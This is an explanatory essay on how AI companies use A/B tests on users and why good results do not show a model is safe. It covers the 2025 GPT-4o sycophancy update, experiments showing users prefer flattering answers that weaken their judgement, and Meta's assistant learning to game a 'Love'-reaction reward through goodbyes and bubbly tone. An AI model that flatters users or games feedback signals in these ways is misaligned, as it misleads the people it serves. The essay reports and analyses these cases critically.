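# When A/B Testing on Users Is and Is Not Safe for Frontier AI

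## What an A/B test measures and how AI companies use it

In an A/B test, or online controlled experiment, a company randomly assigns users of a live product to different versions and compares their outcomes. In the simplest case, a control group keeps the old version and a treatment group gets the new one. Web companies have used the method for about two decades to choose page layouts, search rankings and advertising formats. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, now use A/B tests to decide which model their users will talk to.

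An A/B test is often the last check before a new model reaches everyone, so it matters what a good result shows. Companies developed the method to answer commercial questions, such as whether a change makes people click more or come back more often. Whether it can also show that a change is safe depends on how the method works.

### How the method works

Suppose a company wants to know whether people use its chatbot more after a change of model. Its metric is the number of days on which a user opens the chatbot during a one-week test. A program uses each user's account number to assign them, effectively at random and with equal odds, to the old model (the control arm) or the new one (the treatment arm), and they keep that model all week. Each arm has 25,600 users. By the end of the week, control users have opened the chatbot on 3.00 days on average and treatment users on 3.06.

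Random assignment lets the company attribute the difference to the model. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a widely used textbook (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020), gives an example of how a comparison without it can mislead. Microsoft Office 365 subscribers who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel. This is because heavy users see more crashes and also tend to stay, not because crashes make people stay. In a randomised test, nothing about a user influences which version they get, so apart from chance differences, the two groups differ only in the version.

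The quantity that the company wants is the average treatment effect: the mean outcome if everyone had the new version minus the mean outcome if everyone had the old one. In the notation of Larsen, Stallrich and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments*, user i has two potential outcomes, Yᵢ(1) with the new version and Yᵢ(0) with the old, and the effect is

τ = (1/n) Σ E[Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)].

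Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same user in the same week, so the usual estimate is the difference between the two group means, here 3.06 − 3.00 = 0.06 days.

The two arms would differ somewhat by chance even if the models were identical, and the standard error measures the typical size of that difference. If the number of days has a standard deviation of σ = 2 across users, the standard error of the difference is √(σ²/n + σ²/n) = 2 × √(2/25,600), or about 0.018 days, where n is now the number of users in each arm. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 0.025 to 0.095 days. It excludes zero, so the company would call the result statistically significant.

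The same arithmetic gives the number of users a company needs in a test. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists, and the usual target is 80%. An estimate must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true effect δ must be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, or 2.8 standard errors in total. Solving for the number of users per arm gives 2 × 2.8² × σ²/δ², which practitioners round to 16σ²/δ². With σ = 2, detecting a change of 0.05 days takes 16 × 4 / 0.0025 = 25,600 users per arm. Detecting half that change, 0.025 days, takes four times as many users, or 102,400 per arm, because δ is squared in the formula.

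Because of this squaring, even very large companies can't detect some changes they might care about. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a shop whose visitors spend $1.25 on average, with a standard deviation of $6. Detecting a 5% change in revenue takes 147,456 users per arm, which a small start-up can manage. A company with revenue of $50 billion might care about a change of 0.02%, worth $10 million a year, but would need 9.2 billion users per arm, more than the population of the Earth. The best-known method for reducing the required sample, CUPED, subtracts the part of each user's outcome that can be predicted from their behaviour before the test. This multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the outcome and the earlier behaviour. A correlation of 0.7 roughly halves the number of users needed, which would still leave the large company needing billions.

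The estimate is an average. A gain of 0.06 days could mean that everybody used the chatbot slightly more, or that five users in a hundred gained two days each while two in a hundred lost two days each. The estimate also relies on the assumption that one user's outcome does not depend on which version other users have, which statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption. Larsen and colleagues consider it reasonable in many settings and devote a section of their review to those in which it fails.

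### Choosing what counts as better

A real A/B test produces far more than one number. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) reports that experimenters at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, could choose from more than 6,000 metrics. Most of these are used for diagnosis. Experimenters choose the winning version using the overall evaluation criterion, which is a single metric or a weighted set of metrics.

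A badly chosen criterion can reward a worse product. Bing's long-term goals were a larger share of searches and more advertising revenue. If the search results get worse, people search again and click on more advertisements, so both numbers rise for a while before users leave. Bing's managers and analysts instead chose a criterion that favors as few queries as possible within each task and as many tasks or visits per user as possible. Kohavi, Tang and Xu say that a criterion must be measurable within the test, and that the company must have grounds to believe it drives the long-term goal. The test itself cannot establish how good those grounds are.

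Alongside the criterion, experimenters track guardrail metrics, which must not get worse even if the criterion improves. The textbook gives the example of a cruise ship, whose operator might experiment with the food or the lighting but should not accept a loss of passenger safety for a gain in either. Its example for software is the crash rate. A guardrail is the natural place for a safety measure in an A/B test, but it has the same statistical limits as any other metric. "No significant change" on a guardrail means that the test found no change large enough for it to detect, which is weak reassurance if the test has little power to detect the harm in question.

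Companies rarely release a new version to all users at once. In a ramp-up, they increase the share of users who get the new version in steps and check the metrics at each step. An A/B test can be one of those steps.

### Why software companies came to rely on it

In 2012 a Microsoft employee suggested lengthening the headline of advertisements on Bing. Managers gave the idea low priority, and no one tried it for more than six months, until an engineer saw how little code it needed and tested it on live users. Within hours, revenue rose enough to set off an alarm meant for software bugs. The change raised revenue by 12%, or more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, and did not hurt the main measures of user experience. Kohavi and Thomke call it the best revenue-generating idea in Bing's history.

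The story is popular among experimenters because nobody predicted the result, and broader records show that most tested ideas fail to help. Across Microsoft, about a third of tested ideas improved the metrics, a third made no difference and a third made them worse. At Google and Bing, where earlier tests had already used up the easy gains, only 10% to 20% of experiments had positive results. Kohavi, Tang and Xu collect similar estimates from other firms, including a success rate of about 30% for Slack's attempts to raise revenue. These figures come from people who run experiments for a living, and some of the "failures" must be real improvements too small for the test to detect. Even so, they are decent evidence that a team's own confidence is a poor guide. The third that made the metrics worse is the most relevant to safety, because many of those changes would have shipped without a test.

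Once the infrastructure exists, running another test also costs almost nothing, and Kohavi and Thomke think any company with a few thousand daily users can run them. But the infrastructure itself costs money. Microsoft's central experimentation team had more than 80 people, and part of their work was to check the testing system. In an A/A test, for instance, both groups get the same version, so the system should report no significant difference about 95% of the time. Such checks uncovered hundreds of invalid experiments.

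By 2017 Microsoft, Amazon, Booking.com, Facebook and Google were each running more than 10,000 experiments a year. Bing tested about 80% of proposed changes this way before releasing them. *Top Challenges from the first Practical Online Controlled Experiments Summit* (2019) reports that the thirteen organisations represented at a December 2018 meeting had together tested more than 100,000 treatments in a year. Most tests last two weeks or less. Kohavi, Tang and Xu recommend judging tests by a criterion that a company can measure in one to two weeks, and Larsen and colleagues advise against simply running a test longer to gain statistical power.

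According to the textbook, A/B testing needs thousands of users who do not affect one another, metrics that people have agreed on, and changes that are easy to make. A recommendation algorithm meets these conditions. Aircraft flight control software needs a different approval process, through the US Federal Aviation Administration, and in medicine some of the interventions an experiment would require may be unethical or illegal. A new chatbot model is as easy to swap as a recommendation algorithm, but people also ask it about their health and private troubles, which brings it closer to the cases the textbook excludes.

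### What AI companies say about their own tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed updates to ChatGPT as of May 2025. For each update, OpenAI combined many smaller training changes, which it had tested separately, into one candidate model. It first ran the candidate through offline evaluations, which were fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality that OpenAI treated as a proxy for usefulness. Experienced staff then did spot checks, informally called "vibe checks", in which they talked to the model to see whether anything felt wrong.

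Safety evaluations came next, and a model that failed them could not launch. They mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user, though OpenAI also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. It also had evaluations for hallucination (confident falsehood) and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a release. OpenAI also tested its most capable models for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and put them through red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company try to provoke harmful behaviour.

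The A/B test came last, with a small number of users. OpenAI says it recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of usage. These measure how users react to the model, not how many people it harms. The safety work took place in the earlier steps. OpenAI has since promised to block a launch if proxy measurements or expert judgement indicate a problem, even when the A/B results look good. It also said it would sometimes add an opt-in "alpha" phase.

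OpenAI's investment in the method has grown since then. In September 2025 it announced the purchase of Statsig, a company whose platform runs A/B tests and switches features on and off for chosen users. OpenAI was already a customer, and its *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025) describes the platform as central to how the company shipped products. Raji, Statsig's founder, took charge of product engineering for ChatGPT and for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. MarTech's *Amplitude and Statsig deal raises questions for customers* puts the price at $1.1 billion. In May 2026 the analytics firm Amplitude took over Statsig's brand and outside customers, a deal its chief executive, Skates, announced in *Amplitude and Statsig Partnership*. OpenAI kept the engineers and statisticians, and MarketBeat reported that Skates told investors OpenAI would continue to run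 the technology internally.

Meta has published the most statistical detail. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes fifteen successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta ran a seven-day A/B test on each new version, typically with 10% of traffic in each arm. Meta used two metrics to decide the outcome. Engagement breadth is the average share of days in the week on which a user engages. Engagement depth is the amount of engagement among users who engage at least once. Seven of the eight versions tested beat the baseline, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The exception, version 12, gained 0.05% in breadth and lost 2.9% in depth.

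Depth can mislead because the new model can change which users are counted. A version that drove away casual users would raise the average among those who remained. Reporting breadth alongside depth guards against that. Neither metric measures safety, and Nie and colleagues do not claim that either does. Meta deployed only models that had already passed automated safety evaluations and a red-team review, the same order as at OpenAI.

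Meta's account also shows how closely A/B tests can be tied to training. Meta used conversations from the deployed model to train the next one, and it changed its reinforcement learning method after a variant produced better engagement in A/B tests. A Bing experiment selects among changes that engineers thought of, whereas Meta's metrics help shape the model's behaviour over several rounds, so any gap between the metric and users' interests has more chances to widen.

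A second Meta project trained directly on a user reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a model to predict which answers from the company's assistant, Meta AI, would receive a heart-shaped "Love" reaction. They then trained two versions of the assistant to earn more of these reactions, giving that goal a moderate weight in one and a strong weight in the other, and tested both against a baseline on live users. The moderate version raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7% and the strong version by 28%. Users give the reaction to only about 0.1% of messages, so an arm with a million prompts, the minimum in the test, would receive roughly a thousand. If the arms were near that size, the 28% gain is well outside chance and the 9.7% gain only just. Han and colleagues also scored the models offline for helpfulness and safety. Both scores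 fell as the weight on Love increased, a decline that could not be detected from the live reaction rate.

Google engineers tested a version of Gemini fine-tuned on the company's own software work against the ordinary Gemini, with 29,000 active internal users. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) reports a power analysis, which many accounts of AI tests lack, and a 23.1% drop in the back-and-forth needed to satisfy a request. Some employees in the control group noticed that they had the weaker model and looked for ways around the experiment to get the other one back. When people switch groups, the groups are no longer randomly assigned, which makes the results less reliable.

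xAI describes something closer to a ramp-up. Between 1 and 14 November 2025 it gave early builds of its Grok 4.1 model to a growing share of live traffic without announcing it, and ran blind comparisons with the previous model along the way. Users or evaluators preferred the new model 64.78% of the time, according to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025). The announcement gives no number of comparisons and does not specify who judged them.

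Anthropic has published less about its testing, but an episode in 2026 shows why control groups are useful. Three changes had made its coding tool, Claude Code, worse. Each reached a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, and Anthropic found it hard to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. At first, neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of the tool reproduced the problems. A broader set of evaluations later found that one of the changes, an instruction to write shorter answers, had lowered quality by 3%. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, Anthropic now plans gradual rollouts, and waiting periods before wider release, for changes that might affect the model's intelligence. Comparing randomly chosen users on the old and new versions over the same days directly addresses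 this kind of confusion.

Anthropic also experiments with its commercial terms. When a new price list left Claude Code out of the $20-a-month plan, the company's head of growth described the change as a small test on about 2% of new sign-ups. The software developer and blogger Willison doubted the figure because everyone he had asked was seeing the new list. Outsiders usually can't check how many people a test has reached.

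### Two questions and seven premises

Debates about A/B tests on AI models often confuse whether a test shows that launching the new version is safe with the separate question of whether running the test is itself safe and permissible. Testing two shades of blue harms nobody, but it reveals nothing about safety. Nobody should run a trial that gives a suspected poison to half its subjects, even though the results would be highly informative.

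A test result is a safety signal if it should change one's estimate of how much harm a launch would do. Suppose a company puts the chance that a new model causes a particular harm at 10%, and its test would raise an alarm 80% of the time if the model did cause the harm and 5% of the time, by chance, if it did not. If the test runs without an alarm, the chance of harm falls to about 2.3%, which makes the result a strong signal. But if the metrics do not respond to the harm at all, the alarm rate is 5% either way, and a test without an alarm leaves the chance at 10%, however many users took part.

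The problem is worse if the harmful quality is also popular, because a harmful model is then more likely to win than a harmless one. If a harmful model would win 60% of the time and a harmless one 30%, a win raises the probability that the model is harmful from 10% to about 18%. For example, users in the A/B test liked the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew within days because of its sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with users at the cost of truth or their interests.

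So a good result supports a launch only under certain conditions. Assume that the experiment is technically sound, with proper random assignment and no bugs. For any given harm, the argument from a good result to a safe launch then needs five premises:

1. The metrics record the harm. The estimate compares only what the company has logged, so a harm that leaves those numbers alone leaves the result alone too.
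2. The harm appears during the test, which usually means within a week or two.
3. The harm falls on people in the test and is large enough per person to detect. In the chatbot example, a test with 25,600 users per arm would miss a true change of 0.02 days about four times in five. Across 100 million users the same change comes to two million days of use a week.
4. The harm does not depend on which version other people have. The company wants to compare a world in which everyone has the new version with one in which nobody does. A test observes a mixture of the two.
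5. The harm is frequent enough to count. If it strikes one user in 100,000, about three in four treatment groups of 25,600 people would contain no case at all.

Whether the company may run the test in the first place depends on two more:

6. Exposure is limited and reversible: few people get the new version, and the company can withdraw it before lasting damage occurs.
7. The people exposed are people whom the company may expose without asking them.

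The first five premises must all hold for each harm separately. The same test can be excellent evidence that a model does not crash or refuse ordinary requests but give no evidence about whether it deepens a user's delusion. A company that reports a good A/B result therefore says something definite about safety only if it also says which harms the test could have found.

The two groups of premises also conflict. Detecting small effects and rare events requires more users and longer tests, while the sixth premise calls for fewer users and shorter tests. If a harm affects one user in 10,000, the treatment group needs a million people to include about a hundred cases, which means about a hundred people are harmed during the test. Web companies could mostly ignore this conflict because the worst outcome of a typical test was that some users saw a clumsy page for a week.

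## Harms the test's metrics do not record

A bug in a Bing experiment once gave users very poor search results, but it looked like an improvement on two of the search engine's main measures. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%.

The test correctly showed that the bug caused users to search more and click on more advertisements. It would have been a mistake to conclude from these increases that users were better off. The first premise in the argument from a good result to a safe launch is that the metrics record the harm, and here they recorded it as an improvement.

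An A/B test can measure what users choose, such as how often they visit or which of two answers they pick. It can also measure what they say they like, through ratings. What is good for them is a separate matter: whether they found what they needed, believe true things, and make decisions they will later stand by. Usually the three go together well enough for business purposes. When they come apart, the error differs in kind from the random error that a confidence interval describes. Suppose someone could score how good each version is for its users, on the same scale as the metric. Write τ_M for the new version's true effect on the metric, τ_W for its true effect on users' welfare, and τ̂ for the test's estimate. Then

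τ̂ − τ_W = (τ̂ − τ_M) + (τ_M − τ_W).

Adding users to the test shrinks the first bracket, which is random error, but does not change the second. In the earlier chatbot example, 25,600 users per arm gave an interval of 0.025 to 0.095 extra days of use. With 100 times as many users and the same estimate, the interval would run from about 0.0565 to 0.0635. The company would then know the number of extra days almost exactly, but it would have learned nothing about whether they benefited anyone.

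A misread metric can also make a good change look like a failure. Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *A Dirty Dozen*, describe a test on Microsoft's MSN.com that moved a block of links higher up the page. The share of displays that led to a click fell by 40% because the number of times users saw the block rose by 200%, while clicks rose by 74%. Revenue also rose, and the team judged the change a good one.

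### Why Bing chose sessions per user

Kohavi and colleagues explain the Bing result by splitting the month's queries into three factors:

queries per month = (users per month) × (sessions per user) × (distinct queries per session).

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. In an A/B test the company decides how many users go into each arm, so the number of users can't show which version is better. The number of queries per session is ambiguous, because people may search more when they are struggling to find an answer and less when they have given up. Kohavi and colleagues therefore want it as low as possible, provided that users still complete their tasks. They treat sessions per user as the key number to increase, because satisfied people come back more often.

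Suppose a user visits ten times a month and makes two queries per visit, or 20 in all. The bug raises queries per visit to 2.2 and the total to 22, a 10% gain. If the user later gets fed up and visits only nine times, the total falls to 19.8, below the original 20. Frustration therefore looks like a gain in total queries until people start visiting less. Sessions per user would not have risen just because each search took more effort.

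Using session counts to measure success assumes that a better experience brings people back, and the test can't check that assumption. It is reasonable for a search engine, because people arrive with a task, leave when they have finished it, and can easily switch to a competitor. People return to a chatbot for more varied reasons. A session count can't distinguish a user who comes back because the chatbot fixed a spreadsheet from one who comes back because it praised a business plan, or one who comes back because making decisions without it has become difficult.

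OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also says OpenAI watches whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. The sycophantic GPT-4o update had done well on return visits a few months earlier.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the spring of 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reconstructs an update to the model from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers built many candidate versions, each with a slightly different training recipe, and OpenAI ran A/B tests on the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. Four employees said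 that users preferred the responses of one of these versions, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, called Model Behavior, also tried HH and thought it felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI's own account is milder, saying that hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but that some were more worried about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The accounts disagree about how clearly the testers named the problem, but both say that OpenAI had a warning from people who had used the model and followed the metrics instead.

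The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI says that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

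OpenAI traces the problem to training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

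A simplified example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, and each of three changes favours the flattering answer by 0.4 points. With any one change, the honest answer still leads by 0.6 points, so testing each change separately reveals little wrong. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

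OpenAI did test the combination, because HH was the finished candidate. The A/B test could have caught the problem if any of its metrics had got worse as flattery increased, but some improved instead. None of the offline evaluations used to decide on launches tracked sycophancy either. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement after the withdrawal, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

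It's less obvious why people in the A/B test liked a model that so many others mocked a few days later. Each test user saw only their own conversations, so they may have mistaken compliments for fair assessments. After the launch, people could post their compliments side by side and see that praise was worthless if a joke café received the same praise as a serious plan. The loudest critics may also have been a minority whose dislike barely affected the average. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to settle this.

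### How much weight to give the testers

OpenAI says it chose between positive test results and subjective concerns raised by a few expert testers. It now says launching was the wrong call, and it has promised to let expert judgement block a launch over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality.

In April, OpenAI's Model Behavior team looked at conversations and judged whether the model behaved well in them, which the metrics did not measure at all. There is a respectable argument for what OpenAI did that month. Experienced people are bad at guessing which ideas will work, and companies adopted A/B testing to replace evidence like the impressions of a few testers. But that poor record comes from predicting which changes will raise a metric, which is harder than judging whether a model behaved well in a conversation.

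How much an objection should count depends on how often testers also object to harmless updates. Neither OpenAI nor Hill and Valentino-DeVries give that rate. If, for example, testers object to 70% of harmful updates and 20% of harmless ones, and the company starts with a 10% chance that an update is harmful, an objection raises that chance to 28%. The earlier example assumed that a harmful but popular model wins the A/B test 60% of the time and a harmless one 30%. With those rates, an objection and a win together raise the chance of harm to about 44%, if the two kinds of evidence are independent.

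When testers suspect a fault that users enjoy, a win in the A/B test makes their objection more worrying. OpenAI treated the win as evidence against the objection, but that would have been right only for a different kind of complaint, such as that the model was slow or confusing. A strong user preference would have been good evidence against that.

The 44% depends on invented rates, but a company could measure the real ones by recording each objection and checking later what happened. Without such a record, the promise to block launches on qualitative grounds is hard to apply consistently. OpenAI does not say in its account how many testers must object, or how strongly, to block a launch, and the next disputed update will also have good metrics.

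### Do users prefer answers that harm their judgement?

The GPT-4o case shows that users can prefer a sycophantic model, but nobody measured what HH did to the people in the test. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured preference and harm in the same people. In its live-chat experiment, 800 participants in the United States each recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it over eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic version of GPT-4o, assigned at random. According to the preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the sycophantic version was told to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the non-sycophantic version was told to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

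This is an A/B test in all but name, with some outcomes that a product test would not normally include:

| Outcome | Sycophantic version compared with the other | Would a typical product test record it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the answers | 9% higher | Yes, through ratings |
| Intention to use the model again | 13% higher | Yes, through return visits |
| Belief that one was in the right | 25% higher | No |
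| Willingness to apologise or put things right | 10% lower | No |

A company that logged only the metrics in the first two rows would launch the sycophantic version. Random assignment worked in this experiment, and the researchers found the harm because they asked about it.

Two more experiments, with 1,605 people, used written dilemmas in which an online crowd had already judged the person to be in the wrong. The effects on judgement were larger. Belief in being right rose by 62% in one experiment and 43% in the other, and willingness to make amends fell by 28% and 21%. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had seen a non-sycophantic answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the rest.

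The design compares approval with disapproval and has no neutral version, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues say that people often took "neutral" answers as approval anyway. The live chats also dealt with deliberately ambiguous conflicts. Some of those participants may have been in the right, and for them the disapproving version was the harmful one. The written dilemmas avoid that problem, but their conflicts were imaginary. All three experiments measured judgements and intentions shortly after a single exchange. They are good evidence that validation changes people's minds while earning higher ratings, but much weaker evidence of how often it damages a friendship.

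In the preprint, participants also described the sycophantic version as objective, fair or unbiased about as often as the other version. A user who mistakes flattery for an impartial opinion has no reason to press thumbs-down. Making the answers warmer or more machine-like did not change their effect on participants' judgement, so a company could remove the gushing tone without removing the harm.

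In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic researchers (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a related pattern in real use of Claude, the company's chatbot. They call an interaction disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less in line with their values. They usually couldn't observe what happened to the person afterwards, so they mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could have this effect. In some conversations, Claude confirmed a user's belief that they were being persecuted. In others, it wrote complete messages to a partner, which the user appeared to send unchanged.

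Sharma and colleagues studied how users felt about such conversations by having a model classify a sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were well below average, however, where the text suggested that people had already acted against their own values or on value judgements they had adopted from Claude, and some users wrote that they regretted a message as soon as they had sent it. Where people appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them, ratings were still above average.

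Ratings can record a harm that the user notices and comes back to report, but they do not record a false belief while the user still holds it, which is when it can do the most damage.

This evidence is observational. Few people rate conversations, those who do may be unusual, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The classifier also makes mistakes. But the pattern held across every subject area the researchers checked, and it is consistent with the randomised results from Cheng and colleagues, which makes it more credible.

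### When user feedback also trains the model

In the cases so far, the company has used the metrics only to choose between finished versions. If it also trains the model to score well on them, the training creates versions that exploit the gap between the metrics and users' interests, including some that no engineer would have proposed.

Meta's experiment with "Love" reactions, described earlier, shows the steps. Meta had sensible reasons for choosing the heart as a target. Han and colleagues found that if a new user's rate of hearts was ten percentage points higher on the first day, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. They also checked their reward model, which predicts hearts, against ten earlier versions of the assistant. Its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts measured in A/B tests.

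None of those ten versions had been trained to earn hearts. When Meta trained the assistant on the predictor, it said goodbye more often. People often give a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The share of answers containing the word rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.0% in the moderately trained version and 2.8% in the strongly trained one. In one example, a user typed gibberish and the strongly trained version repeatedly said goodbye. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The helpfulness score fell by 4% in the moderately trained version and 16% in the strongly trained one.

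The goodbyes are easy to spot, but they can't explain much of the result. If about 2% more answers contain "bye" and each is twice as likely to get a heart, the heart rate should rise by about 2%. The strong version's rate rose by 28%, so most of the gain must have come from something else. Han and colleagues say the most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The heart rate would rise whether lonely people had a nicer time or got more of the validation that Cheng and colleagues found harmful.

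Training also optimises a metric far harder than testing does. Meta's test compared three models. The training run behind each model took around 10,000 steps of 128 items, and kept the best-scoring of four candidate answers for each item. That is more than a million choices per run, each of which could favour a quirk of the reward model.

Training a model on the same signal that the A/B test measures also makes the test less informative. Meta trained the assistant to earn hearts and then judged it by counting hearts. A higher count shows that the training worked, but it is not independent evidence that users are better served. OpenAI likewise used thumbs ratings both as a training reward and as a metric in its A/B tests, so some of HH's popularity was a result of training for the metric. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* reports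 that GPT-4o also learned from side-by-side comparisons, which ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day. Versions trained heavily on these signals did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning.

How harmful this is depends on what else goes into the training. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt a model into disempowering answers, generated up to 32 answers to each, and kept the one the preference model scored highest. Choosing from more answers made disempowering ones neither much more common nor much rarer, which is a better result than the raw thumbs-up data would suggest.

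Companies still use live signals. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chooses which model answers each request and is continuously trained on signals including how often users switch models, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness. Measured correctness is a useful counterweight because flattering the user doesn't make a wrong answer correct.

### Adding a metric for the harm

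If the problem in April 2025 was a missing metric, the obvious remedy is to have a model grade a sample of answers for sycophancy and use the score as a guardrail metric.

OpenAI did build a measure of sycophancy, and it detected differences between models. On a fixed set of test messages, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. OpenAI also reported that in early A/B tests of GPT-5, the prevalence of sycophantic answers fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. A few months earlier, A/B tests without such a metric had favoured HH.

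OpenAI later used the measure as the remedy suggests. When users found GPT-5 too formal, the company made it warmer and announced that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the announcement and complains that "Great question!" had started to appear in answers where it didn't belong. One developer's complaint proves little, but users' line between warmth and flattery may differ from the one used in the tests.

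The approach has also worked for a more serious harm, poor responses to people in mental or emotional distress. OpenAI launched GPT-5 while it was still developing better benchmarks for these conversations. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October 2025 update, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, cut the responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards by 65% to 80%.

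A guardrail doesn't remove the commercial pressure that made it necessary. Some users found GPT-5 cold and missed its predecessor. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI took the preference for GPT-4o's warmth into account when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. That isn't necessarily bad, since a model can be warm without flattering users. But a team that must raise daily use without failing a sycophancy check has a strong incentive to look for versions that barely pass, where errors in the score matter most.

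Harms that nobody has thought to measure are a harder problem. HH is only a partial example, because its harm was already known. Researchers had described the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, Anthropic had built an evaluation for it in 2022, and OpenAI's own published principles for its models discouraged sycophancy. But OpenAI had not yet made a test for it part of its launch process. A more diligent company would have caught the harm, which counts in favour of the remedy.

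However, a sycophancy score does not cover even closely related harms. Anthropic says that reducing sycophancy is "necessary but not sufficient" to deal with the patterns in its study, because users often hand over their judgement and Claude goes along with it. For example, a model can write someone's break-up message without flattering them. Psychiatrists who tested GPT-5 in October 2025 praised its advice but found that it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation, which a score that grades one answer at a time would also miss.

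A company also cannot solve this by measuring everything. If it tracks 100 independent guardrails at the usual 5% significance level, a harmless update will set off five false alarms on average and will almost never pass without one. The company can require stronger evidence for each alarm to keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, but it then needs about 2.4 times as many users to detect the same effect on each guardrail. Teams that face constant false alarms may also start to ignore alarms and miss a real problem.

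Finding an unnamed harm requires a person or a tool to look at conversations without a fixed list of what to find. This is the best argument for spot checks, since a tester can say that a model feels off before anyone has defined what is wrong with it. Software can also help with the reading. Sharma and colleagues used a tool that grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, and this way found people sending scripted messages word for word. But a classifier had already selected those conversations using the researchers' own categories.

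Complaints and odd messages from users are another source of evidence. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one of the first signs of trouble at OpenAI was a set of puzzling emails that Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders received in March 2025, the month before HH. The senders said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, the company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

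## Harms that appear after the test has ended

The argument that a model is safe to launch because it tested well assumes, as its second premise, that any harm appears during the test. A two-week test misses delayed harms, which appear only after it has ended. For example, a programmer who leaves all debugging to a chatbot may take months to discover that they have become worse at it. By then the company has already chosen the model and has probably replaced it.

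The effect of using a new version can change from day to day. If τₜ is the average treatment effect on day t, a 14-day test estimates τ₁ to τ₁₄, and the company has to forecast the effects on later days. How badly the forecast can go wrong depends on whether the effect fades, grows or changes sign.

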